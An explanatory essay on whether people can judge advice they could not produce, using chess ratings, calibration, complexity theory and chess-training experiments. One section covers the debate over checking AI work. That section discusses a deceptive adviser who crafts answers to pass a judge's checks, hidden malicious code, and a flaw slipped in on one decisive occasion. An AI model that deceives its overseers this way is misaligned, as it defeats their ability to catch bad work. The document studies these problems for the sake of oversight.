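# Judging advice one could not have produced

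## What is the difference between recognising good advice and producing it?

People often recognise a good move, proof or plan that they would not have found themselves. Assessing somebody else's answer is a different ability from producing one, and in many tasks it seems easier. People often rely on this ability in ordinary life, as when a patient accepts a surgeon's plan or a homeowner accepts a builder's, though neither could have drawn up the plan. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied the difference, which now also concerns people who check the work of AI systems. It remains uncertain how far above their own level people can judge, and whether they notice when they have passed that limit.

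A chess player can be rightly sure that a move is good even though he did not find it. For example, a club player is attacking a king in the corner behind its own pawns, and a friend suggests moving his queen next to the king, where a rook can take it. He had not considered the move because it seems to give away his strongest piece for nothing. Once he sees it, he needs only a few seconds to work out why it is good. His knight protects the queen, so the king cannot take it and the rook must. The rook then fills the king's last free square, and the knight gives checkmate on the next move, a pattern called smothered mate.

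Most good chess advice is harder to verify than a checkmate in two moves. The friend might instead recommend a quiet bishop retreat whose purpose becomes clear only ten moves later. The club player may agree just as confidently, with much less evidence that the advice is right.

Alex, an amateur chess player, played a game with advice from three stronger players. In his comments on the write-up, *Deception Chess*, he said they recommended many moves that he recognised as good but "would otherwise not consider". Asking whether a move left him better off than the alternatives was much easier for him than asking what the best move was.

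Here, *generating* means producing a good answer, move or plan unaided, from all the possibilities. *Judging* means assessing one that someone else has supplied. A *candidate* is one of the options before the judge, and an *adviser* is the person or system that supplies candidates or reasons for them. In chess, for example, a player has 20 possible moves in the starting position and usually many more in the middle of a game, according to the developers of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Someone generating a move has to search among all of these, while someone judging advice may have only one or two to consider.

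### Abilities that everyday speech runs together

"Good judgement" can refer to several abilities, and a person may have one without the others.

| Ability | In chess | In ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| Generating: finding a good option | A player finds the queen sacrifice with no help. | A homeowner works out how to cure a damp wall. |
| Choosing: picking the better of two given options | A player compares a bishop retreat with a pawn advance and picks the stronger. | A homeowner compares two contractors' plans for the wall. |
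| Vetting: telling whether a single option is good enough | A player sees only the retreat and decides whether it is safe to play. | A patient decides whether to accept the one treatment on offer or keep looking. |
| Judging the adviser: telling who deserves trust | A player decides which of two coaches to follow, whatever they recommend. | A patient decides which of two doctors to believe. |
| Knowing one's own reliability | A player knows how often he is right when he feels sure about a move. | A homeowner knows how often the contractors he felt sure of did good work. |

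Choosing and vetting are easy to confuse because both start from a supplied candidate, but choosing requires only a ranking, while vetting requires some idea of how good a candidate has to be. A player can correctly see that one move is better than another even when both lose. If the only candidate is bad, there is no better one beside it to reveal the fault. A homeowner with two quotations can notice that only one contractor has dealt with the drainage, but with one quotation he must already know that drainage matters.

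Luck also helps a chooser more than it helps a generator. A player who guesses between a good move and a bad one will be right half the time, but one who guesses among thirty legal moves, only one of them good, will be right about once in thirty. So a player who chooses correctly in 60% of positions and finds the best move in 30% has not shown that he is twice as good at judging moves as at finding them.

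The same contrast appears in tests of general knowledge. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of research on confidence, shows how an experimenter can test one piece of knowledge in several ways. She can ask "What is absinthe?", ask how probable it is that absinthe is a precious stone, or ask whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. Someone who can't answer the first question may still get the last one right, perhaps because the word "liqueur" stirs a memory, or perhaps because he knows enough about precious stones to tell that absinthe isn't one. Ruling out the stone lets him choose correctly without knowing anything about the right answer. A chess player can do the same when he sees that one of two moves loses a rook and picks the other without understanding it.

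A person can judge an adviser without evaluating the advice. A patient who cannot follow either doctor's reasoning can still ask about their training, their past results and what each stands to gain. Judging the adviser can succeed where judging the advice fails, and vice versa.

### How chess players measure strength

The claim that someone judges "above his level" presupposes a measure of level. Chess has one in the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. Each player has a number, and the difference *d* between two players' numbers predicts the score that the higher-rated player can expect:

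expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If one player is rated 200 points above the other, the exponent is −0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. The formula gives only this total, which could come from 76 wins and 24 losses or from 52 wins and 48 draws.

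A gap of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.91. Alex played one game against a computer program and won. The write-up gives rough guesses of 800 to 900 for his rating and 1200 to 1300 for the program's, a gap of 400 points at the midpoints. Without advice, he could have expected about 9 points from 100 such games.

The formula is an approximation. The international chess federation, FIDE, uses a printed table instead, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, an older handbook text, describes the formula as close to that table. In the current regulations (FIDE, 2023), the table gives 0.76 for a gap of about 200 points, as the formula does, and 0.92 for a gap of about 400. Real results have differed more. In *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, Milvang (2024) reports that outcomes did not follow FIDE's table in his earlier analysis of 53,305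 tournaments from 2010 to 2014. FIDE compressed its whole rating scale in March 2024. Ratings also compare players only within one pool, so a 1500 on a website and a 1500 from a national federation may represent different strengths.

Ratings are also difficult to use in studying advice because they combine generating moves with judging them. A rating summarises the results of whole games played without help, so it is mostly evidence about generating. It also partly reflects judgement, because players think of several moves and then have to judge their own ideas. Two players might reach the same rating differently, one by having better ideas and the other by rejecting more of the bad ones. The rating does not distinguish between them, and there is no reason to expect them to be equally good at judging a coach's suggestions.

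The scale also stops working when an adviser is so much stronger than the person it advises that their games no longer show how much stronger it is. To place Stockfish on a human scale, a person would have to get at least a handful of draws and wins against it, which its developers regard as almost impossible.

### An outside standard for a good move

A chess program of this kind, called an *engine*, looks ahead through its own possible moves and the opponent's replies, assigns a number to each position it reaches, and picks the line that leads to the best number, assuming the opponent replies with the best moves. Players traditionally read the number in pawns, or in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns), so +1.0 meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. Stockfish now ties the scale to results, so +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong engine, and 0.0 means a draw is nearly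 certain.

Human games are less orderly, and the chess website Lichess converts the engine's number into winning chances with a curve fitted to games between players rated about 2300:

winning chances (%) = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

The conversion to winning chances matters because the same loss in centipawns can reduce those chances by a lot or a little. A player who loses 300 centipawns in a level position drops from a 50% chance of winning to about 25%. A player who is already ahead by 1,000 centipawns and loses 300 drops only from about 97.5% to 93%.

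This gives an exact sense in which chess advice is good or bad. Lichess points out that, from an engine's standpoint, no move can improve a player's winning chances. If a strong move is available, the engine's evaluation of the position already reflects it, so a move can only preserve those chances or reduce them. A good candidate move therefore reduces them little or not at all, and a researcher can grade any choice by the size of the reduction.

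Stockfish is an imperfect standard. It discards more than 90% of possible moves as it searches, and its developers concede that it sometimes misses short checkmates as a result. These misses hardly matter when grading a club player's choices. A more serious limitation is that Stockfish can assess whether a move is sound but, according to Lichess, "can't tell us how difficult it is" to find. Its scores don't measure the player's judgement, so researchers have to test people to learn whether they recognise moves they could not have found.

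Even so, hardly any other kind of advice can be checked this well. An engine can grade both the move a player chose and the one he turned down, within seconds and regardless of who won the game. A patient learns how he fared on the treatment he took, but not how he would have fared on the other or whether he would have recovered with neither. The homeowner's wall may stay dry for five years because the contractor was right or because the summers were dry. People who judge advice in such conditions can go a long time without discovering how good they are at it.

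### Calibration

The last row of the table concerns the match between confidence and accuracy, which psychologists call *calibration*. Suppose a player compares two moves in each of 100 positions and says each time that he is 80% sure of his choice. If an engine confirms 80 of the choices, he is well calibrated. If it confirms only 70, he is overconfident, and if it confirms 95, he is underconfident. The figures are from an illustration by Lichtenstein and colleagues.

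Calibration is a property of many judgements taken together. A single wrong answer given with 70% confidence is not a calibration error, since a well-calibrated person will be wrong in three out of ten such cases. A person can also be perfectly calibrated without any skill at the task, for example by tossing a coin to choose between two moves and reporting 50% confidence every time.

A scoring method helps to keep these things apart. Give each judgement a 1 if it was right and a 0 if it was wrong, take the difference between that number and the stated confidence, square it, and average over all the judgements. Lower scores are better. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a way of splitting this score, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy:

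score = p(1 − p) + calibration error − resolution

Here *p* is the share of judgements that were right. Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share of judgements that were right at that level of confidence. Resolution measures how well the person's confidence separates judgements likely to be right from those that were not.

Suppose three players each choose correctly in 70 positions out of 100, so that p(1 − p) is 0.21 for all of them. Anna says "70%" every time. She has no calibration error and no resolution, so she scores 0.21. Boris says "90%" every time, which adds a calibration error of 0.04 and raises his score to 0.25. Clara says "90%" in 50 positions and is right in 45 of them, and says "50%" in the other 50 and is right in 25. She is as well calibrated as Anna, but her resolution of 0.04 lowers her score to 0.17. The three are equally good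 at choosing, but only Clara knows which of her choices to check again, which is what someone with a stronger adviser most needs to know.

Tournament players do not estimate their own strength very well, even though they have public ratings. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had an average of almost 19 years of tournament experience. On average, they put their ability 89 Elo points above their actual ratings. By the formula above, a player who really was 89 points stronger than his rating would score about 0.63 against an opponent with the same rating, rather than the 0.5 the ratings predict. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed. The survey asked about playing strength, which depends mainly on generating moves. Players do not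 normally get a comparable record of how well they judge other people's suggestions, so they have less to correct a mistaken belief about that ability.

### Which ability is at work?

Alex's win does not show which ability people use when they judge advice well above their own level. Two of his three advisers were secretly trying to make him lose, and he concentrated on assessing their moves instead of testing the advisers themselves. After winning, he named one of those two as the honest adviser, with 70% confidence, so he had judged the advice well enough to win without working out who was honest. But he also treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal, and he avoided positions that looked risky even when advisers pressed for them. A player can follow both of those rules without seeing what is good about a move. Alex may have chosen well between candidate moves, only rejected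 the dangerous ones, or relied on the agreement of stronger players. His opponent also made several mistakes.

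## Why might checking be easier than finding, and where does the argument stop?

The best-known reason to expect judging to be easier than generating comes from computer science. Computer scientists study a strict form of judging called *checking*, which means following definite steps to establish whether a supplied answer is right. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *The P versus NP Problem* introduces checking with a guest at a party who wonders whether he knows anyone there. If the host suggests Rose, by the dessert tray, he can tell with one glance whether he knows her. Without the suggestion, he has to walk round the room and look at everybody.

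### Answers that are quick to check

At a party of fifty, the suggestion saves the guest at most 49 glances. In other problems the saving grows enormously with the size of the problem, *n*. Computer scientists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. When n is 10, a method that takes n² steps needs 100 and one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 1,024, but when n is 100, the first needs 10,000 and the second about 10^30.

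In a sudoku, the solver fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. If 50 cells are empty, there are 9^50 ways to fill them, or about 5 × 10^47. Solvers rule out most of these by reasoning, but they can still spend a long time on attempts that fail. Checking a completed grid is much simpler. As Bonato explains in *The P vs NP problem*, a person only has to scan the rows, columns and boxes. There are 27 of these, and the checker must also confirm that the original digits are unchanged.

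Factoring works the same way. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson 2011) uses the number 1591 as an example. Someone looking for its prime factors can divide by 2, 3, 5 and so on until reaching the twelfth prime, 37, which works. Someone who is told that the factors are 43 and 37 needs only one multiplication, (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9 = 1591. A person with a quick method for multiplying but none for factoring can therefore confirm factors that they could not have found.

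Checking of this kind doesn't depend on trusting the source. The mathematics website Wild Maths gives 4,719 = 11 × 11 × 13 × 13 as an example of a factorisation that is hard to find and easy to check. The product is actually 20,449, and readers can find the error by multiplying the factors themselves.

The class P contains, roughly, the problems that an efficient method can solve. The class NP (for "nondeterministic polynomial time") contains the problems whose solutions an efficient method can check, however hard they are to find. Every problem in P is also in NP. If the two classes were the same, anyone who could check solutions efficiently could also find them efficiently, which Aaronson compares to everyone who appreciates a great symphony being able to compose one. Nearly all specialists assume that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

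### What the conjecture leaves open about people

The conjecture is about how the work grows as problems get larger, and it doesn't limit what a particular person can do with a particular problem. An efficient check may still take far more steps than anyone could do in their head. Aaronson doubts that unaided people can quickly solve even all the problems in P.

The symphony is also only an analogy. Composing great music would belong to NP only if some efficient procedure could recognise great music, and Aaronson considers the possibility that no such procedure exists for great art or poetry. A symphony can move a listener even if his reaction is not a reliable test of its quality. A club player's feeling that a quiet move looks strong may be closer to that reaction than to checking a sudoku grid.

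Another limit matters more for advice. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that would work for every large puzzle that has no solution. Similarly, one hole is enough to show that a plan is unsafe, but the claim that a plan has no holes covers every place where one could be. People who take advice usually want to know whether that claim is true.

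### Writing a program that halts

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues that the slogan "verification is easier than generation" rests on a biased sample. People who think about P and NP spend their time on problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. In his view, the conjecture that P ≠ NP supports only the narrower claim that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy.

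His counterexample concerns computer programs, some of which finish ("halt") while others run forever. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, but no program can decide for every program whether it halts, as Alan Turing proved in the 1930s. Suppose a programmer had a program H that always gave the right answer. She could then write another program, D, that takes a program's text and runs H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text. D then loops forever if H's output is "yes" and stops if it is "no". When she runs D on its own text, a "yes" from H makes D loop and a "no" makes it stop. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

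The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the writer can choose one simple program, such as the "hello" program, which plainly halts, while the checker must be ready for all programs. Factoring avoids this problem. Suppose someone multiplies 37 by 43 and announces that 1591 is the product of exactly two primes. She needs only one multiplication, but a checker who receives only 1591 has to factor it, and nobody knows an efficient way to factor very large numbers on an ordinary computer. If she also hands over 37 and 43, checking is easy again.

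How hard an answer is to check depends on what the adviser supplies with it. A programmer can explain why her program halts by pointing to a counter that starts at 100, falls by one on each pass and ends the program at zero. A checker can also ignore the adviser's reasons and solve the problem herself, so in principle checking an answer never has to be harder than finding it, but that doesn't help someone who asked for advice because she couldn't solve the problem.

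### Rejecting what one cannot check

Paul Christiano, who studies how people can supervise AI systems, replied that most people's intuition comes from everyday experience of delegating work. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit.

He also thought that Wentworth could have used a much simpler example. Suppose the task is to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The maker can pile it to twelve inches. If he makes it 6.0000001 inches instead, the checker needs very precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means to verify it. But she can also just tell him to make it taller. Similarly, someone who asked for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and halts when it finds one. He can't tell whether it will ever halt, so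 he asks for another.

This is a good answer to borderline cases, as long as a clearer solution exists. But a club player who rejects every move he can't verify will play only moves simple enough for him, and will lose much of the benefit of a stronger adviser.

The reply also assumes that the judge knows when a check has failed. If the pile is twelve inches tall only because there is a bucket under the sand, the judge will measure it, be satisfied and have no reason to ask again. Wentworth made the general objection that a deceptive adviser, one who wants the judge to choose badly, will look for answers that pass the judge's check.

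Christiano answered that people can usually recognise a flaw once somebody points it out. His example was a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. He said that laypeople could recognise the malicious behaviour in the entries he had seen fairly quickly once someone explained the trick. This is part of the case for debate, in which a second adviser argues against the first. The lack of known exceptions did not reassure Wentworth, because people would rarely notice a flaw they could not verify, even if such flaws were common. Confirming one flaw also doesn't show that there are no others.

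They also disagreed about how reliable a check has to be. Wentworth said that reviewing papers seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing an error meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that threat either, and that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat.

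Which standard is right depends on how often the adviser has to get flawed work past the judge. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw in each flawed piece of work, independently of the others. If an adviser submits twenty flawed pieces, the chance that she catches at least one is 1 − 0.7^20, or about 99.9%. If he submits only sound work until one decisive occasion, there is a 70% chance that she misses the flaw. Her reviews would be useful for supervising routine work, but they would offer little protection if a single piece of bad advice could do irreparable harm.

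### Refrigerators, code and diets

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, extends the argument to household goods. He predicts that if he researched his keyboard, refrigerator, carpet or flip-flops in depth, he would usually find faults he had not noticed. These faults would make his life worse, and he would gladly have paid to fix them. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't see. He expects the same problem if people ask AI systems to do safety research and then try to judge the results.

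A buyer who overlooks a refrigerator's faults could hardly have built a better one, so Wentworth's examples are consistent with judging being easier than generating. But they undermine the confidence that people draw from this comparison, because judging can be easier than generating and still be very hard. A buyer needs to know whether he can judge refrigerators well enough, and it doesn't help him much that he would be even worse at making them.

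There is little evidence about the goods themselves. A commenter on Wentworth's post reported the opposite experience, saying that when he looked into popular products, he mostly discovered good features he had not known about. Wentworth agreed that his claim could be tested but said that doing so would take a great deal of work, since it would mean investigating many products in depth.

Wentworth puts the chance that P equals NP at only 10% to 15%, so the disagreement is not really about that. He argues that a buyer can't write down a test for "the best refrigerator for me, by my own long-term values". Even if somebody gave the buyer a proof, he couldn't tell whether it made the right assumptions about those values. Another reader observed that more computing power wouldn't help, because nobody has stated the problem precisely enough for a computer to work on it.

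Wentworth describes a similar difficulty in software. A customer receives a large amount of code from a contractor and wants to know that it does what he intended and has no security holes. Tools can prove that code meets a specification, but Wentworth thinks writing the specification is often as much work as writing the program. A programmer can also keep to techniques she understands, while her reviewer has to deal with whatever she writes.

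In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do, rather than giving a general rule. Sudokus and crosswords are much easier to check than to solve. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some claims take far longer to check than to make. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits people in general.

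Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and a thorough set of tests can replace a tedious reading of the code. But these aids cover only what their makers thought to include. Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build, though a layperson can quickly see whether it works. The layperson can see that photographs load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

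### A mate in three and a lasting advantage

Chess offers claims at both extremes. Suppose each side has 30 legal moves at every turn, and an adviser says that White can force checkmate in three moves. White moves three times and Black twice, so a player searching without help would have to examine 30^5 lines, or about 24 million. If the adviser also supplies the winning strategy, meaning White's correct move after every possible reply, only Black's two moves can vary, which leaves 30^2, or 900, lines to check. At one line a second, the search would take about 281 days and the check 15 minutes.

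Advisers seldom supply a complete strategy, which contains 931 White moves: one for the first turn, 30 for the next and 900 for the last. If the adviser names only the first move, 30^4 (810,000) lines remain. If he shows a single line that ends in mate, he has covered one of Black's 900 possible pairs of replies.

Players can still verify many mates at a glance because the opponent has so few legal replies. In the smothered mate described earlier, Black had only one legal reply to the queen sacrifice, so there was only one line to check. When the opponent keeps having many replies, even a complete strategy soon becomes too large to check. With 30 replies to each move, a mate in *k* moves has 30^(k−1) lines, which is about 20 trillion for a mate in ten.

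A claim of lasting advantage is harder still to check, because the analysis doesn't end in checkmate. An adviser who recommends a quiet bishop retreat is claiming that White can meet every reply, and every reply after that. There is no fixed move at which the checking can stop. Fraenkel (1996), in *Combinatorial Games*, contrasts this problem with planning a round trip through a list of cities within a set cost. The solution there is a single route, and a checker only has to add up the costs. In chess, White needs a move that leaves an answer to every Black reply, and so on, so the solution is a tree of moves. A player checking the bishop retreat has to stop somewhere in that tree and decide whether the position is good, which takes the same kind of judgement he was trying to check.

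Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an n × n board is *EXPTIME-complete*. EXPTIME is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Mathematicians have proved that some problems in EXPTIME have no efficient solution, so n × n chess has none either. This result doesn't depend on the unproved conjecture that P and NP differ.

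The result probably limits checking too. If every winning position had a short proof that an efficient method could check, generalised chess would belong to NP, and so would every other problem in EXPTIME. Most specialists think that NP does not contain all of EXPTIME, though nobody has proved this. If they are right, even a perfect and honest adviser could not always give a careful judge a quickly checkable proof of a true claim.

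None of this applies directly to ordinary chess. The theorem describes how difficulty grows with the size of the board, and *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*, an online catalogue, notes that chess on an 8 × 8 board is finite. According to *chess is hard*, an online explainer, the proof also drops the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Short mates remain tractable even on large boards. Brunner and Demaine note that an efficient method can decide whether a player has a mate in *k* when *k* is fixed. By that standard, searching 24 million lines counts as easy, though a club player would not find it so.

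Advice about a game can be easy to check even when the game has a huge number of possible continuations. Fraenkel (2006) points out that nim can have more moves than chess and still have a very easy winning strategy. Players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. To check a move, a player writes the size of each remaining heap as a sum of different powers of two. The move is winning if every power appears an even number of times. Suppose the heaps are 3, 4 and 5 and an adviser recommends taking two from the heap of three. That leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5. Since 5 is 4 + 1, the powers 1 and 4 each appear twice, so the advice is right. Fraenkel thinks chess is unlikely to have such a shortcut.

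### When checking is cheap

Checking takes little effort when the judge has a clear standard, the adviser can give a short demonstration, and any flaw shows up in a single step or part that the judge can examine separately. Advisers can often help with the demonstration by showing their working, but they can do less about the standard if the judge doesn't know what he wants.

Flaws are especially hard to catch when they don't show up in any single part of the work. A checker can go through a fully formal proof line by line without seeing where it is heading, because each line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Most work is less orderly. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 people on a project do their jobs correctly. The product fails, and the worker who built one connector can't tell, even afterwards, whether his part was at fault.

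This has happened to mathematicians too. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map on which neighbouring countries must differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the mistake. In one step, Kempe swapped colours in two parts of the map at once. Each swap worked on its own, but making one could spoil the other, so a reader who checked them separately would have found nothing wrong.

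## How can the gap be measured in games?

A chess player may pick the better of two moves in most positions but seldom find the best move unaided. This difference doesn't show that he has a separate talent for judging. Even if he relied on the same, often mistaken, sense of how good a move is for both tasks, he would score higher at choosing between two moves, because fewer wrong moves could mislead him. To measure a real gap, a researcher has to work out how much of the difference arises in this way and separate the player's contribution from that of the adviser who supplied the candidate moves.

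### One sense of quality, two scores

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people distinguish a signal from noise, gives a simple way to do the first calculation. Suppose one legal move is best and all the others are equally bad. The player rates each move with some error, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. He rates the best move higher than the others by an average of *d′* ("d-prime"), and he always picks the move he rates highest.

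Take d′ = 1, so that the best move stands out by one standard deviation, and give the player a choice between that move and one other. He is right whenever the best move's impression is the higher of the two. The difference between the impressions averages 1. Both contain error, so its variance is 1 + 1 = 2 and its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The average difference is therefore 1/1.41 = 0.71 standard deviations above zero. If Φ(x) stands for the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean, then

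chance of choosing correctly between two = Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76

Now the same player has to find the move himself among 30. The best move has to make a stronger impression than all 29 others. If its impression is x, each of the others falls below it with probability Φ(x), and all 29 do so with probability Φ(x)^29. Averaging over the possible values of x gives

chance of finding the best of 30 = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^29 dx ≈ 0.18

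where φ is the height of the normal curve. The figure is so low because the luckiest of 29 bad moves makes an impression about two standard deviations above its true quality, which is usually enough to beat a good move that stands out by only one.

| How far the best move stands out (d′) | Right when choosing between 2 | Right when finding among 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure guessing) | 50% | 3% |
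| 1 | 76% | 18% |
| 2 | 92% | 49% |
| 3 | 98% | 81% |

The two scores in each row come from the same ability. Dividing each score by a guesser's score doesn't make them comparable either. At d′ = 1, the player does about 1.5 times as well as a guesser when choosing and more than five times as well when finding, which would wrongly suggest that he is better at finding.

The model is useful because it predicts one score from the other. The hypothetical player in the first section finds the best move in 30% of positions and picks the better of two moves in 60%. Finding 30% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4, and someone with that d′ should choose correctly about 85% of the time. So although this player appeared to be better at judging moves than finding them, he is much worse at judging than his finding score predicts. A choosing score well above the prediction would be evidence of a special ability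 to judge.

Whether that prediction is fair depends on the model's assumptions. The figure of 30 is realistic. *Emergent Complexity in the Decision-Making Process of Chess Players* (Chacoma and Billoni, 2024) reports an average of about 30 legal moves per position in both championship and beginners' games. But players dismiss many of these immediately, without forming an impression of each, which leaves fewer rivals and makes the best move easier to find than the model implies. They may also dismiss the best move or never notice it, which makes finding it harder. The model assumes that a player's impressions are equally accurate in both tasks, although someone comparing only two moves can spend more time on each. It also assumes that his errors are independent, but a player who fears for his king may underrate every attacking move.

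Choosing scores also depend on which wrong move the experimenter offers. In the model, this move is no more tempting than any other bad move. In an experiment, scores will be high if the wrong move simply loses a rook, but low if it is a natural-looking mistake.

Chacoma and Billoni's results fit one of the model's predictions, that players find the best move more often when it stands out. They used Stockfish to measure the gap between the best and second-best moves in 3,000 games from world and European championships and 3,000 Lichess games between players whose ratings averaged below 1500. At both levels, players were more likely to find the best move when the gap was larger. After the first few moves, championship players who went on to win found the best move more than 90% of the time in positions with an above-average gap.

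Some of these large gaps occur when the best move is obvious. If the opponent has just captured a bishop, recapturing is far better than anything else, and every player sees it. An engine's gap also differs from d′, since the smothered mate in the first section is far better than the alternatives but still easy to overlook.

### What the candidates contribute

Many positions have several moves of nearly equal value, so counting only the best one as correct is too strict. Grading each choice by how much it lowers the player's winning chances avoids this problem, but it doesn't show who deserves credit for a good result.

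Suppose a player's own moves lower his chance of winning by 15 percentage points on average. An adviser suggests three moves, which lower it by 0, 2 and 10 points. If the player picks one at random, he loses (0 + 2 + 10)/3 = 4 points on average. He improves by 11 points without judging the advice at all, and perfect judgement could add only the remaining 4. A study that compared his play with and without advice might therefore report that he used the advice very well even if he had picked at random.

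The random pick therefore serves as the baseline, and the judge's own contribution is

(chosen − average) / (best − average)

where each term is the winning chance that a move leaves him with. Random picking scores 0 on average and perfect judgement scores 1. If he picks the move that loses 2 points, he has saved 2 of the 4 points available and scores 0.5. If he picks the one that loses 10, he scores −1.5, since he would have done better to roll a die.

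A single position can give a misleading score. If three suggestions lose 0, 0 and 0.3 points, the average loss is 0.1, and a player who picks the third scores −2 for a mistake that hardly matters. It is better to sum the numerators and denominators separately over many positions, then divide. The baseline also depends on whether the player may ignore the advice. If he may, his own move becomes a fourth option, and a random pick among the four loses 6.75 points on average. With one candidate and no alternative, the best and average losses are equal, so the measure is undefined and can't be used for vetting.

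In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) separated the chooser from the candidates in this way, using programs instead of people. Maia, a chess program that learned to imitate human players, and Leela, which learned only by playing against itself, played as a team against Stockfish. When both proposed the same move, the team played it. Otherwise, a chooser picked between their moves. The researchers tried several choosers over 1,000 games each, counting a draw as half a win.

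| Who chose | Team's score |
|---|---|
| Nobody: Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Nobody: Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Random pick | between the two |
| A stronger engine, at its best | 0.501 |
| A program trained on the team's results | 0.544 |
| An "oracle" that played out both moves | 0.799 |

The oracle tried each candidate against a copy of the actual opponent and picked the one with the better result. It only approximates the best possible chooser, but it can stand in for "best" in the formula. With the oracle as "best", the strong engine captured 25% to 33% of the available improvement, depending on the exact result of the random pick, and the trained program captured 36% to 43%.

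At its deepest search, the strong engine would have scored 0.942 playing its own moves. Restricted to two weaker players' suggestions, it scored about half that. Part of the loss came from the candidates, since even the oracle scored only 0.799. The rest came from how the engine judged them. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when weaker players had to continue. A human coach can make the same mistake by recommending a sharp sacrifice that only the coach could follow up.

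The trained chooser did better although it was given only the position, not the suggested moves. It learned from results which of the two programs to follow in that position. When the researchers examined its workings, they found no sign that it was predicting the moves and evaluating them. It was evaluating the programs, though it had learned something about chess, since it attended more to pieces under attack than to others.

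They then repeated the experiment with stronger versions of Leela, increasing its advantage over Maia. The engine and the trained program improved on Leela's own score only when that advantage was smallest. The oracle still found large improvements in all these teams, because Maia occasionally had the better move at a moment that mattered. The other choosers had difficulty identifying these moments because they were rare. No human took part in these games, so the figures show how the measure works but give little evidence of how well people choose.

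### Training apps for choosing and finding

In *a chess training app for imitation learning*, Brendan Long describes an app he built that shows users a position from a real Lichess game and two possible moves, usually the one the human played and one that Stockfish rates higher. The user picks the move that looks better, then sees the engine's evaluation and the next few moves played out.

Long wants users to be right about 80% of the time, and he adjusts the difficulty mainly through the gap in winning chances between the two moves. In the lowest rating band, 0 to 400, the median gap is 0.441, so the better move typically has a winning chance 44 percentage points higher than the other. The median gap falls to 0.315 for ratings from 1200 to 1600 and 0.185 from 2000 to 2400. In the top two bands it is 0.065 and 0.081.

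These numbers are the app's settings, not a finding about how fine a difference players can see at each level, and Long says they still need calibration. He chose them partly by how deeply an engine must search to detect the difference. The slight rise in the top band is another reason not to infer a precise law from them. The ratings are also specific to the app. Long derived them from the ratings of the players whose moves users are judging, and he thinks a user's rating in the app is very unlikely to match their real chess rating.

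In the signal-detection model, a user who hits the 80% target exactly has a d′ of about 1.2 and would find the best of 30 moves about 23% of the time. So even if every user hit the target, this would not be evidence of a special talent for choosing.

One reader objected that the app leaves out much of the difficulty of real games, where players often go wrong because the right move never occurs to them. Narrowing a position to two moves is already a lot of progress, and the two on the screen are often not the two a person would have been considering. Long agreed, and said he was tempted to add a mode in which users look for the engine's move themselves. He had concentrated on easy problems because he expected beginners to benefit most. Another reader found that one of the moves often plainly lost a piece, so rejecting it taught little.

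This objection counts against the app as a training tool. Removing the search for candidates does suit an experimenter who wants to measure judgement, provided she also tests the same people on that search. However, users know how the app selects its moves, which gives them a clue. If one move looks natural and the other looks bizarre, a user may correctly guess that the bizarre one came from the engine without seeing why it is good.

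In another app, players have to find a move without being given candidates. The developer's announcement, *blunder.clinic, dont blunder*, explains that the app shows positions where someone of the player's level made a serious mistake. The player only has to avoid making one too. The developer used Maia to estimate the probability that a player of a given rating would find the best move, and classed positions as easy if it was above about 75% and hard if it was 40% to 50%. An earlier version set the hard level below 25%, and in testing, players rated above 2000 did not consistently get perfect scores on positions meant for players rated 1200.

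The announcement also shows how much a finding score depends on what counts as success. The app accepts any move that leaves the player's winning chances within 4 percentage points of what the best move would give. In a quiet position, several moves may pass, so even a player choosing moves at random will sometimes succeed. A player who scores 60% on these positions might find the engine's first choice in far fewer of them.

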